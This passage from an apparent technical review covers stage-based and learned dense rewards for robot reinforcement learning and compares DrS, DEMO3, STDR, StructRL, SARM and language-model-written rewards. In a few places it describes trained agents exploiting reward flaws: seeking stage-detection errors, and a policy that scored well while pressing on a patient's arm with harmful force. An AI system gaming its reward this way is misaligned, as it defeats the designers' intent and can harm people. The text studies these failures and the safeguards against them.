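
R(s′) = tanh(Discriminator₀(s′)) + tanh(Discriminator₁(s′)) + tanh(Discriminator₂(s′)).

Agents did much worse with this version. The sum doesn't guarantee that a later stage gives a higher reward than an earlier one. For example, an empty gripper waiting at the goal may look so much like the end of a successful attempt that the discriminators for later stages give it high scores. In the DrS formula, the same gripper stays at stage 0 and its reward can't exceed 0.33. The stage number is therefore essential even when a learned score fills the gaps.

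The first phase of DrS produces a policy as well as a reward. In the third experiment, Mu and colleagues took this policy, which could already pick up and place the training objects, and continued training it on the test objects with the learned reward, a hand-written reward or the semi-sparse reward. All three versions improved quickly at first. The learned reward gave the best results, slightly ahead of the hand-written one, while results with the semi-sparse reward varied widely between runs. Because the policy already had some skill, it did not have to find its first reward by chance. The semi-sparse reward still gave inconsistent results, which suggests that guidance within a stage helps an agent refine a skill as well as discover it.

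### Learning the reward from camera images

DrS learns its reward before applying it to new objects. López Escoriza and colleagues adapted the idea so that a single agent learns the reward and the task together. Their method, DEMO3, also works from camera images, whereas most DrS experiments gave the agent exact positions from the simulator.

DEMO3 builds on TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a *world model*. This network compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers and the reward will change after an action. The agent plans by trying out sequences of actions in the model before it moves. DEMO3's stage discriminators take the compressed images as input, and its world model learns to predict the filled-in reward instead of the stage number alone. The reward formula is the same as in DrS, including the constant of 1/3.

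DEMO3 labels attempts more precisely than DrS. It labels each moment with the highest stage the agent reaches from then on, and it trains each discriminator only on moments from its own stage. Suppose the arm grasps the object, then drops it out of reach. DrS gives the whole attempt the label 1, so even the moments after the drop count as positive examples for the stage 0 discriminator. DEMO3 counts those moments as negative because no grasp follows them.

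Before the agent starts practising, it also learns to copy the demonstrations, a technique called *behavioural cloning*. This first policy chooses many of the early actions, and planning with the world model gradually replaces it. About half of the data in each update comes from the demonstrations, so that the agent's own early failures do not greatly outnumber them.

López Escoriza and colleagues tested DEMO3 on 16 simulated tasks in four groups, comparing it with TD-MPC2, plain behavioural cloning, and two other methods that use demonstrations. MoDem combines a world model with pretraining but does not learn a reward. LaNE rewards the agent for exploring near the demonstrations and uses a pretrained image network. The table gives final success rates averaged over five runs.

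| Task group | Tasks | Stages | DEMO3 | MoDem | LaNE | TD-MPC2 | Cloning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill manipulation | 5 | 3 | 76.4% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Meta-World | 5 | 2 | 78.0% | 71.4% | 7.7% | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| ManiSkill humanoids | 2 | 3 | 92.0% | 41.7% | 3.5% | 16.7% | 24.0% |
| Robosuite | 4 | 1 | 87.5% | 25.3% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 31.0% |

DEMO3 has the highest success rate in three groups and is three percentage points behind LaNE in the fourth. López Escoriza and colleagues report an average advantage in data efficiency of 40%, and of 70% on the harder tasks. These figures somewhat favour DEMO3. The researchers gave each task the fewest demonstrations with which the best method could still solve it, so a method that needed a few more would look much worse than it is.

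Stages cannot explain all of DEMO3's advantage either. The Robosuite tasks have only one stage, so their stage reward is the same as the sparse reward. Yet DEMO3 has its widest margin over MoDem on these tasks, at 62 points. On Meta-World, where tasks have two stages, the margin is less than 7 points.

A better test of the learned reward is to remove it and change nothing else. The agent then trains on the stage number alone, but still learns from the demonstrations before and during practice. On the five ManiSkill manipulation tasks, this reduced version far outperformed TD-MPC2, so pretraining and repeated use of the demonstrations explain much of DEMO3's gain. The learned reward made a clear difference mainly on long tasks, such as inserting a peg into a hole, and when demonstrations were scarce. With only five demonstrations, only the full method made meaningful progress on peg insertion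 and cube stacking.

Demonstrations and learned rewards thus partly do the same job. An agent that begins by copying a successful attempt will often reach the next sub-goal without guidance inside the stage, in which case the stage number may be enough. With few demonstrations, the copied policy fails more often and the agent has to find more of the way between stages by itself. Adding the learned reward takes little extra computing time. On Robosuite, 100,000 steps took DEMO3 5.19 hours and TD-MPC2 4.84 hours, about 7% less. But those tasks require scoring for only one stage, so the difference could be larger on other tasks.

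### Scoring progress instead of success

A discriminator is not the only way to fill the gaps. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, describe STDR, which estimates how much of the current stage the agent has completed. A network learns this from videos of successful attempts: a frame a quarter of the way through a stage has a progress value p of 0.25. For a task with K stages, the reward is

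R = k/K + p/K,

with a flat 1 for success. In a task with four stages, an agent halfway through stage 2 would earn 2/4 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. The best possible reward in one stage equals the lowest in the next, so the stages never overlap.

Progress is easier to interpret than a discriminator's score, but a model trained mainly on successes can give high values to unfamiliar failures. Yang and colleagues therefore add several safeguards, including playing parts of the training videos backwards to provide examples of falling progress and setting p to zero when an image is too different from the demonstrations.

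They also tested each half of the reward separately on two tasks, opening a window and pressing a button, with four runs of each version. With the stage part alone, agents started to improve later and their results varied widely, although they eventually reached a high success rate on the window task. Agents with only a progress score for the whole task finished with lower success rates. So both halves contributed, as in DrS. The stages here come from a trained network that can make mistakes, so the stage-only version might have done better with exact tests from a simulator.

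On three ManiSkill tasks, the full reward did about as well as the hand-written one at pulling a cube (96% success for both) and pushing it (94% against 93%), but much worse at picking it up (63% against 96%). The sparse reward reached 1% at best. Picking up the cube needs a secure grasp, which is hard to judge from a camera image in which the gripper is small, whereas the DrS grasp test uses contact forces.

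*IG-RFT* (2026) reports a similar result from fine-tuning vision-language-action models on packing parcels and shelving drinks. Success rates were lower with only a reward for the whole attempt or only a reward for the current subtask than with both. The subtask reward also helped the robot complete more intermediate steps in attempts that failed.

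## How much human work do stage indicators save?

Mu and colleagues estimate the saving by comparing two pieces of code for opening a cabinet door. ManiSkill's hand-written dense reward for this task has over 100 lines, about ten terms and more than 20 constants, and its developers spent more than a month on it. The stage indicators for DrS take seven lines and one constant.

### What the month went into

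ManiSkill's reward for the door combines several measurements:

- the angle between the gripper and the nearest of several suitable grasps
- the distance from the gripper to the handle
- how far the point between the fingertips lies inside or outside the handle
- how far the door has opened, and how fast it is opening
- how fast the handle is still moving and turning once the door is open enough.

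It also contains yes/no tests that add bonuses or switch terms on and off. Each term needs one to four constants, such as a weight and the limits beyond which a measurement stops counting.

Some of these constants depend on each other. While the door is opening, the robot earns up to 1.5 for the door's speed. That term disappears once the door is open enough, so a robot that pulled quickly would lose reward when it succeeded. The developers had to notice this conflict and correct it, which they did by adding 1.5 back at that point, on top of a bonus of 2. In a note in the released code, a developer asks whether one of the limits is a problem.

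Tuning is slow because designers can judge a reward only by training an agent with it. If a training run takes a day, trying one alternative value for each of 20 constants takes 20 days, and trying every combination would take about a million runs. Designers can train several agents at once, but results vary between random seeds, so each version of the reward needs more than one run.

The indicators avoid most of this work. Mu and colleagues wrote one test for whether the gripper holds the handle and one for whether the door has opened to 90% of its limit. The benchmark's success signal supplied the last test and the 90% figure. The only additional constant is a maximum angle in the grasp test, which they left at its default.

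Other tasks needed similarly little code. Each of the three DrS task families needed only one new test. The one for faucets checks whether the handle is turning faster than 0.01 rad/s. López Escoriza and colleagues used 19 tests, such as whether a peg is aligned with its hole, in addition to the success checks for their 16 tasks.

### What the comparison leaves out

The seven lines rely on existing code: the success test, a function that checks for a grasp, and a simulator that reports the position and speed of everything in the scene. Most of this does not distort the comparison, because a hand-written dense reward also uses the simulator's measurements, and any project needs a success test to find out whether its agent works. Writing the grasp function would be extra work in a new simulator, but many tasks can share it.

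DrS also has its own settings, including the constant α and when to stop training each discriminator. Mu and colleagues list a single set of values for the robot tasks, so people seem to need to choose these settings only when they adopt the method, not again for each task.

The figure of a month is weaker evidence because it is a recollection rather than a record of working hours, and it covers only one task. Mu and Su also co-wrote ManiSkill, so they were in a good position to know how long the work took, but they are not independent. The cabinet door is also a favourable example. The pick-and-place formula given earlier has only five terms, so replacing it would probably save less work.

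It is also unclear whether the two pieces of code produced equally good results, since Mu and colleagues do not claim that their learned reward matched the hand-written one for doors. Some of the month spent on the hand-written reward may therefore have improved performance.

Mu and colleagues did not time anyone writing indicators. Typing seven lines takes minutes, but choosing the stages and checking the tests takes longer. Even if that took a week, it would be about a quarter of the time the dense reward took. Indicators therefore probably save a lot of writing and tuning time on a task like this, although nobody has measured how much.

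### Who makes the demonstrations?

The comparison of code also leaves out the demonstrations. DrS used 100 each for pick-and-place and faucets, and 200 for doors. Mu and colleagues describe their source only as a trained agent. That agent probably learned from a hand-written dense reward, since agents had little success on these tasks with the semi-sparse reward. If so, the door experiment depended on the month of work that DrS is supposed to save.

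López Escoriza and colleagues made all the demonstrations for DEMO3, between 5 and 100 per task, with agents they had trained on dense rewards. All 16 tasks therefore already had a working dense reward, so the experiments do not show that DEMO3 would save any work for a team without one.

People could instead make the demonstrations by steering the simulated robot. At two minutes each, including failed attempts, 200 demonstrations would take less than seven hours. At ten minutes each, they would take about 33 hours, still far less than a month. Much of the saving would therefore remain, although the origin of the demonstrations weakens the evidence for it.

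López Escoriza and colleagues did not test human demonstrations, but they cite earlier work suggesting that the source of the demonstrations makes little difference. Some robots are also hard to steer. Each action of the humanoid in their experiments has 25 numbers, compared with 7 for the ManiSkill arm.

Both methods can in principle run without demonstrations, which would eliminate the human effort of collecting them. But both teams used demonstrations in their main robot experiments. Without them, training would take longer and might never succeed on the hardest tasks.

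DrS also needs a full training run to learn the reward before anyone can reuse it. The run is mostly computing time, during which people can do other work. The discriminators add little to that time because they are much smaller than the policy network.

### What reuse changes

Reuse spreads this work over many objects. Mu and colleagues needed one demonstration for every 16 new objects in pick-and-place, but about 33 for every new door.

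But people can reuse a hand-written reward too. ManiSkill's door reward calculates suitable grasps from the shape of each handle, and Mu and colleagues used the hand-written rewards on the same test objects as the learned ones. The month of work therefore also covers a whole family of tasks, so reuse alone does not increase the advantage of stage indicators over a hand-written reward. A new family, such as opening jars, would need new indicators for a learned reward or a new formula for a hand-written one.

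### How people write dense rewards

Studies of reward designers give some independent support for the view that this work is slow and unreliable. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% of 24 surveyed experts said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent's goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The reward consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty. Participants chose these numbers as well as the learning algorithm and its settings.

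Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Although the available algorithms could learn from the true goal alone, 97% of participants added further guidance. Fifty-three percent submitted a reward that encouraged the wrong behaviour in at least one layout of the grid. One participant's reward made it best for the agent to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

Participants also discarded good rewards. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 22 people tried several rewards and chose one that worked in at least the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them had rejected a reward that performed clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

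A separate computer experiment suggests that people may have to repeat the tuning when they change the training set-up. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 versions of the four numbers and ranked the versions by performance. When they changed the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

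In a one-hour grid-world session, experts made mistakes even with only four numbers, and the door reward has more than 20. We cannot infer from that session how long it takes to write a reward for a robot. Stage indicators remove the need to choose weights, because the stage number sets the reward, but people can still choose poor stages.

A direct test would time people writing both kinds of reward for the same robot task. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) already timed people designing rewards for several grid worlds, either one at a time or all together. For robot tasks, the main obstacle is training time. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a study in which 11 practitioners tuned reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The researchers left out most existing design tools because they need too much training for an interactive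 study.

### When a language model writes the reward

People no longer have to write dense rewards themselves, because language models can write them. Two systems from 2024, Text2Reward and Eureka, established this approach. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such methods, Text2Reward gives a language model an instruction and a simplified description of the environment, and the model writes the reward code. In one version, a person comments on videos of the trained agent, and the model revises the code in response.

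Eureka automates reward revision. A language model reads the environment's source code and writes several rewards. The system trains an agent on each, keeps the one with the best result and gives the model training statistics to help it write the next batch. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka with GPT-4 matched human experts in 83% of 29 environments.

In 2025, López Escoriza and colleagues still thought that such methods struggled with precise manipulation, but results have since improved. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) introduced RDA, a system in which a model that can interpret images also analyzes videos of the trained agents to look for the cause of each failure. On 12 ManiSkill tasks, both RDA and a version of Eureka that used the newer GPT-5 clearly outperformed the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards. Only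 RDA solved the hardest task, plugging in a charger.

Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, report similar progress on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, such as stacking blocks and removing a bottle cap. The sparse reward led to an average success rate of 1.4%, five earlier search methods reached 64% to 79%, and their own method, ARBO, reached 92%. ARBO gives an AI agent the full record of earlier rewards and results and lets it decide what to examine and try next. The method depends on a capable model, however, and one weaker model produced almost no improvement.

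These systems need far more computing time than DrS, because most of the agents they train serve only to test a reward. RDA trains 20 agents for each ManiSkill task, in five rounds of four, with 50 million steps per agent, or a billion steps in total. ARBO tests up to 128 rewards per task. Li and colleagues say that each test takes hours and a full search takes hundreds of hours.

The table compares the three approaches. The figures for the first two come from the cabinet-door task, and those for language models come from the tasks just described.

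| | Hand-written dense reward | Stage indicators with DrS | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people write | Over 100 lines, more than 20 constants | 7 lines, 1 constant | A description of the task |
| Demonstrations | None | 200, in principle optional | None |
| Training runs to obtain the reward | At least one per revision | 1 | 20 to 128 |
| Reported human time | Over a month | Not measured | Not measured |

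People still have to check what the agents learn. In one test in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. The trained policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. An automated judge had also been scoring videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the videos themselves. Hand-written and stage rewards need such checks too, so a fair estimate of human work would include them for all three approaches.

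### Is a hand-written reward still the right comparison?

The hand-written reward is still a useful test of whether a learned reward works, but it is no longer a good measure of how much work stage indicators save, because a team that wants a dense reward today would probably ask a language model to write one first. The language model needs a written description of the task, while stage indicators need seven lines of code and perhaps some demonstrations. Either approach might take a few hours more human work than the other.

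Computing time is now a stronger reason to use stage indicators, at least in theory. DrS learns its reward in one training run, while a language model's search for a reward needs dozens. But Lee and colleagues and Li and colleagues did not test their systems against stage rewards, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did not make that comparison either. A fair test would give each method the same success check and the same total number of training steps, including the steps spent on discarded rewards and on producing demonstrations. It would also measure the time people spend on writing, recording and checking.

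The difference in computing time may also be smaller than the table suggests. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divided a budget of 16 candidate rewards in several ways on ten Meta-World tasks. On seven of them, a single batch of 16 worked about as well as several smaller rounds with feedback. Teams can train all the agents in a single batch at the same time, which shortens the wait even though total computing stays the same. Language models can also write stage indicators, so a person may not have to write even the seven lines.

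## Can models supply the stages instead of people?

A stage reward requires choosing the stages and detecting which stage the agent is in. In DrS, people choose the stages and write tests that the simulator evaluates. Models can now choose the stages, detect them, or do both. Language models seem able to choose stages, at least for household tasks with familiar steps. Detection is simple with a simulator but much harder from camera images alone.

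### Language models that choose the stages

Yin and colleagues automate the choice of stages and use the simulator to detect them. Their method, StructRL, trains vision-language-action models on long tasks, such as putting food in a bowl and then the bowl in the fridge. Before training, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 receives a short task command and a list of requirements, but no demonstrations, examples or list of the tests available in the simulator. It outputs an ordered list of sub-goals, such as "place chicken in bowl", in a fixed format.

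Fixed rules then turn each phrase into a yes/no test. The verb determines the type of test and the nouns its objects, so "place chicken in bowl" becomes a test of whether the chicken is in the bowl. The program discards a test if it already passes at the start, if it duplicates another, or if the task's 100 demonstrations don't reliably show how long the sub-goal takes. Training uses the remaining tests without calling the language model again.

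The language model never has to choose a threshold. For example, a test for a closed door uses the benchmark's existing limit. In RDA, their reward-writing system, Lee and colleagues similarly prompt the model to avoid numeric thresholds unless the success condition contains them. So people still supply the thresholds, but they already did this when they built the benchmark.

The final list of stages depends on the rules as well as the language model. The prompt specifies a grasp before each placement, but the default lists for 16 kitchen tasks contain 38 sub-goals and only one grasp. The filtering presumably removed the other grasps.

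As described earlier, StructRL pays for a sub-goal only after its prerequisites are complete. The amount depends on speed:

reward = β/(1 + T/T_d).

T is the time since the last rewarded sub-goal, or since the start of the episode for the first one. T_d is the average time the demonstrations took to complete the sub-goal once its prerequisites were complete. The constant β, which Yin and colleagues set to 0.6, is an upper limit on the reward for each sub-goal. If the demonstrations took 10 time units and the robot also takes 10, it receives 0.6/(1 + 1) = 0.30. It would receive 0.40 for taking 5 units and 0.20 for taking 20. The robot receives another 2 for completing the whole task.

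Yin and colleagues tested the method on RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen where a robot arm on a moving base carries out the 16 tasks. The table shows success rates for the vision-language-action model GR00T-N1.5, which had already learned from human demonstrations.

| Training | All 16 tasks | The 8 longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 38.6% | 27.9% |
| Best rival reinforcement-learning method | 41.5% | 30.6% |
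| StructRL, stages from Qwen3.5-9B | 45.7% | 31.2% |
| StructRL, stages from Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.1% | 37.6% |

StructRL also came first with a second vision-language-action model, π0.5, although by a smaller margin (45.8% against 41.9%).

Most of the gain comes from rewarding sub-goals at all. With a reward for final success only, GR00T-N1.5 reached 41.3%. A fixed reward of 0.3 for each sub-goal, in any order, raised this to 47.4%. Adjusting the reward for speed brought it to 47.9%, and enforcing the prerequisites brought it to 49.2%. These are averages over three evaluations, and the 49.2% figure has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the two smaller gains could partly be chance. The repeated evaluations also don't measure how much results would vary if the researchers retrained the policy.

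The speed adjustment can lower the success rate when estimates of T_d are poor. When Yin and colleagues replaced the demonstration times with an equal share of the time limit for each sub-goal, success fell to 43.1%, well below the result with fixed rewards. A team without demonstrations would probably do better with fixed rewards. The value of β matters less within a moderate range. Values of 0.6 and 1.0 gave almost the same result, but 0.2 gave only 40.0% and 2.0 gave 46.5%.

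The choice of language model matters too. With stages from Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller open-weight model, StructRL kept just over half of its advantage over the best rival. The loss was largest on the longest tasks, where almost no advantage remained. On medium-length tasks, Qwen's stages did slightly better than those from Claude Opus 4.8, at 60.6% against 59.0%. Yin and colleagues did not train an agent on stages chosen by a person, so the results show that automatic stages are useful but not that they are as good as human ones.

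A language model can also write the detection code. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4o a description of the task and of the numbers that make up the state. In one reply, it lists the sub-goals and writes a Python function that works out the current stage and a second function, Φ, that measures overall progress. The agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) after each step, plus a bonus for success. This is potential-based shaping, so even a poor estimate of progress leaves the best policy unchanged.

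Their agents succeeded almost every time at lifting an object out of a hole and at standing a peg upright, while rival methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. But the policy also takes a description of the current sub-goal as input, so the detection code has to keep working after training, even on a real robot, where the simulator's numbers aren't available.

### Learning both jobs from videos

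STDR, the method from Yang and colleagues, needs neither a list of stages nor simulator state to detect them. It starts with 30 videos of successful attempts at each task. A vision-language model from the Qwen3 family receives the task description and a sample of numbered frames from a video, and returns the first and last frame of each stage. The program repeats the request if the stages don't cover the whole video in order. The model may divide one video into four stages and another into five, so the program chooses a typical number, K, based on several videos.

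A smaller network, which Yang and colleagues call a stage discriminator, then learns to recognise the current stage from a short sequence of recent images. The discriminators in DrS instead score the chance of getting past the stage. The large model's labels can be somewhat inaccurate, because the smaller network only has to learn the general order of events.

With STDR's reward of k/K + p/K, described earlier, an error in the detected stage k is costly. With four stages, moving to the next stage too early adds 0.25 to the reward, as much as completing a whole stage. An agent can learn to seek out such errors, so STDR has three safeguards:

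- **Unfamiliar scenes:** a separate network learns to reconstruct images from the demonstrations. If it reconstructs the current images badly, the program resets the stage to 0.
- **Uncertain progress:** as images become less familiar, the program relies less on the predicted progress and more on that of the most similar demonstration frames.
- **Doubtful grasps:** in tasks that require grasping, another network has to recognise a stable grasp before the stage can advance.

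When Yang and colleagues removed the grasp check in two tasks, the stage advanced before the robot had a secure hold, and agents often moved to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. The other two safeguards might give an agent little reward for a good but unusual solution until it completed the task.

Across 14 tasks from Meta-World, ManiSkill and Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen, STDR outperformed VIP and LIV, two rewards based on how closely the current image matches a goal. On several difficult tasks, including pushing an object with a stick, it matched or beat the hand-written reward. It did much worse than the hand-written reward at picking up a cube, the ManiSkill result described earlier, even though STDR uses its grasp check for tasks of this kind.

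On the three ManiSkill tasks, a policy that copied the same videos without further practice succeeded at most 13% of the time, far less often than agents trained with STDR, so the demonstrations alone do not explain these results. But the Meta-World and ManiSkill videos came from expert scripts supplied with the benchmarks, so a working solution already existed for those tasks. A team with a new task would have to record its own videos.

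Yang and colleagues also tried the reward on videos from a real robot arm. After training on ten successful videos per task, the reward rose steadily in five new successes and stayed low in failures, such as when the robot dropped the object. They did not train a policy on the real robot, so this tests only whether the reward can score recorded attempts. They also warn that STDR adapts poorly to tasks whose stages can change order. StructRL can easily express packing the chicken and the apple in either order, but a single numbered sequence can't do so naturally.

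### Detecting stages on real robots

In *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), people choose the stages and a trained model detects them. The main task is folding a T-shirt with two robot arms. People divided the task into five stages in one set of 500 videos and eight stages in another set of 200, and marked where each stage began and ended.

These boundaries correct a problem with using elapsed time as a measure of progress. One shirt may need a single pull to lie flat and another may need several, so a flat shirt could receive a progress label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. SARM instead gives each stage a fixed share of the total, based on the average time it takes. In the five-stage version, the shares are 5% for grabbing the shirt, 5% for moving it to the centre, 25% for flattening, 55% for folding and 10% for putting it away. Halfway through folding is therefore always

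0.05 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.625,

no matter how long the earlier stages took.

The model uses one network to detect the stage from recent images and joint positions, and a second to estimate progress within that stage. Chen and colleagues had it sort 36 real attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. It classified 35 correctly, while ReWiND, which predicts progress without stages, classified 27 correctly.

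SARM's reward mainly changes how much a robot learns from each part of its demonstrations. The program compares the predicted progress at the start and end of a sequence of 25 actions, which lasts just under a second. The sequence gets full weight in training if progress rises by more than 0.01, partial weight if it rises by less, and no weight if it falls. The policy learns by imitating the demonstrations and does not try new actions to earn the reward.

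The table shows the results of training on 200 hours of demonstrations, with 12 trials in each case.

| How the policy learned | Success from a flat shirt | Success from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Copying everything equally | 1 (8%) | 0 (0%) |
| Copying only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 (58%) | 0 (0%) |
| Weights from ReWiND | 6 (50%) | 3 (25%) |
| Weights from SARM | 10 (83%) | 8 (67%) |

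The gain over copying everything is too large to plausibly be luck. The comparison with ReWiND is more informative about stages, but 8 successes against 3 is weaker evidence with so few trials. Neither comparison shows that SARM's reward helps an agent explore. Chen and colleagues did use the reward for reinforcement learning on a simulated cube-picking task and report an improvement, but that task has only two stages and the policy had already learned from demonstrations.

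SARM also needs new stages and annotations for every task. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replace these task-specific stages with one list of 21 actions that recur across many tasks, such as picking, placing, erasing and inserting. They built the list from 200 hours of video covering 100 tasks. A shared detector identifies the action, and another network uses that action to estimate how much of the task remains.

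These actions are not quite stages in the usual sense, because "pick" describes what the robot is doing, not how many sub-goals it has reached. The same action may occur ten times while the robot clears a table, so the second network has to infer the robot's place in the task from the images and the task's name. Detecting the action still helps the model estimate progress. Of two simpler versions of the model, the one that detected actions had a mean squared error of 0.026, against 0.034 for the one that did not. The full model's error was 0.020.

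The detector was correct 85.2% of the time across ten tasks, but its accuracy ranged from 98.3% for folding a T-shirt to 57.7% for putting away an umbrella. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how well the detector would work on a particular new task.

Chen and colleagues then used SARM2 for reinforcement learning on real robots. They kept the original policy and trained a second network to correct its movements, using SARM2's reward and a reward for final success. Over three rounds, the robot practised and the correction network learned from its attempts. The table compares this method with the same starting policy trained on final success alone.

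| Task | Before practice | Final success only | With SARM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold flat shorts | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Fold crumpled shorts | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Clean a whiteboard | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

This is more direct evidence than the T-shirt experiment, because the robot learned from its own attempts and no simulator supplied the reward. People still had to label about 100 early attempts per task, which took two to three hours, and an operator had to reset the scene between attempts.

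The crumpled shorts also show a limit of stage detection. The detector was 97.5% accurate on shorts, but the reward often stayed constant or became noisy while the robot tried to flatten them. SARM2 treats folding and flattening as one action, so even perfect detection would not separate them. It also would not show whether a pull had made the cloth flatter.

### Can a reward do without stages?

*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues against labelling progress on a fixed scale from start to finish. A robot folding a towel sometimes has to pull an edge out again to straighten it. This briefly takes the towel further from its final shape, but labels based on elapsed time still count it as progress.

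In ARM, people label only whether the task moved forward, moved back or stood still between two moments. A model learns to make the same judgement and to recognise when the task is complete. Adding up the forward and backward steps, with the completed task as 100%, produces a progress curve. In one test video, the curve fell from 86.15% to 84.62% as the robot adjusted the towel's edge, close to the dip in the reference labels.

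This kind of labelling is also faster. A person labelled 250 samples in eight hours, compared with 100 when marking stage boundaries. In the same time, Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, could mark the boundaries in about 3,000 samples, and the trained ARM model could label more than 400,000. However, the progress curves produced from Qwen3-VL's boundaries had abrupt steps at the wrong moments.

Mao and colleagues used ARM to weight demonstrations of towel folding, much as SARM does for T-shirts. The policy succeeded 99.4% of the time, against 78.5% with SARM and 62.1% with plain copying. Combining ARM's labels with SARM's weighting rule gave 92.3%, so the labels account for about two-thirds of ARM's advantage over SARM. The result is strong but comes from a single task.

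The objection applies more to the progress labels inside a stage than to stages themselves. SARM and STDR both assume that progress rises steadily with time within each stage of a demonstration. DrS does not, and its stage number falls if the robot drops the object. ARM's labels also leave out how much each step matters, since a small adjustment and a decisive fold can both count as one step forward. The two approaches may be converging, since the people who labelled robot attempts for SARM2 marked each part as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake.

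*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids stages altogether. Its model predicts progress from video and a written instruction, after training on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. In a successful demonstration, the progress label rises evenly from 0 to 1. Failed attempts have no obvious correct progress label, so the model learns from many of them by predicting which of two videos shows the task done better. Nobody has to divide these failures into stages or score each frame.

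Yin and colleagues compared Robometer with StructRL on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks. Both methods used the same starting policy, training algorithm, amount of practice and reward for final success. Yin and colleagues also scaled Robometer's rewards to be similar in overall size to StructRL's.

| Reward | GR00T-N1.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 90.6% | 90.6% |
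| Robometer | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| StructRL | 96.6% | 96.2% |

For GR00T-N1.5, the difference is 12 successes in 500 attempts. Robometer's training data included demonstrations and failures from these same tasks, which should have helped it. But StructRL had a larger advantage because it got object positions directly from the simulator, while Robometer used images. A real robot has no simulator to supply those positions, so this result does not show that stage rewards would do better outside a simulator.

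It also does not test stages chosen by a language model. For LIBERO-Long, Yin and colleagues took the sub-goals directly from the benchmark's success conditions. When they gave a fixed reward for each sub-goal, without adjusting for speed or enforcing prerequisites, GR00T-N1.5 reached 94.7%, only half a point above the Robometer result.

The whiteboard and shorts experiments compare two rewards, neither of which had access to a simulator. From the same starting policy, training with a version of Robometer fine-tuned on the same tasks and labelled attempts led to 10 successes in 12 with flat shorts, 5 in 12 with crumpled shorts and 13 in 20 with the whiteboard. SARM2 did better on all three. But Chen and colleagues updated only a small set of weights added to Robometer, because retraining the whole model would have needed too much memory, so some of the difference may come from this limited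 fine-tuning rather than from the absence of stages.

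## How do the number and choice of stages affect training?

People and models can divide a task in several ways, so it matters whether agents learn well under more than one. Three teams have retrained agents with different numbers of stages. Mu and colleagues got the best results with three stages and found that one was not enough. López Escoriza and colleagues got results close to those of a dense reward with two stages. Yin and colleagues tested a much wider range on longer tasks. They found that about five rewarded sub-goals worked best and that 52 worked worse than none.

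### Merging the stages of pick-and-place

In DrS, pick-and-place has three stages: approaching the object, moving it to the goal, and bringing everything to rest. Mu and colleagues merged neighbouring stages, learned a new reward for each version on the training objects, and used it to train new agents on the test objects.

| Stages | Tests that raise the stage number | Result on test objects |
|---|---|---|
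| 3 | Grasp, placement, full success | Fastest learning |
| 2 (approaching and moving merged) | Placement, full success | Works, but learns more slowly |
| 2 (moving and coming to rest merged) | Grasp, full success | Works, slightly worse than the row above |
| 1 | Full success | Fails |

The two-stage version with a separate stage for coming to rest did slightly better than the one with a separate stage for approaching the object. Mu and colleagues suggest that stopping abruptly may be harder to learn without its own stage. The better version also drops the grasp test, the only test they had to write, so it takes somewhat longer to train but saves that work.

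The one-stage version failed only when new agents had to learn from its reward. On the training objects, the agent that learned alongside this reward ended with a success rate similar to the three-stage agent's. A likely reason is that the discriminator keeps training during the first phase. If the agent finds a state with a misleadingly high score, its subsequent failures help train the discriminator to lower that score. In the second phase the reward is fixed, so the error remains. Having three stages limits the effect of such errors. A wrong score can shift the reward by up to 2/3, but the stage number remains correct, so a later stage always gives a higher reward than an earlier one. With one stage, the score is the agent's only guidance until it succeeds. Mu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

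The experiment also changes more than the number of stages. Under the DrS formula, the reward for success is 3 per step with three stages but 1 with one stage. The training algorithm, SAC, balances reward against randomness in the policy, so the size of the reward could affect learning by itself. SAC adjusts that balance automatically, which should reduce this effect. Removing a stage also removes a discriminator, so a single small network has to cover a longer part of the task.

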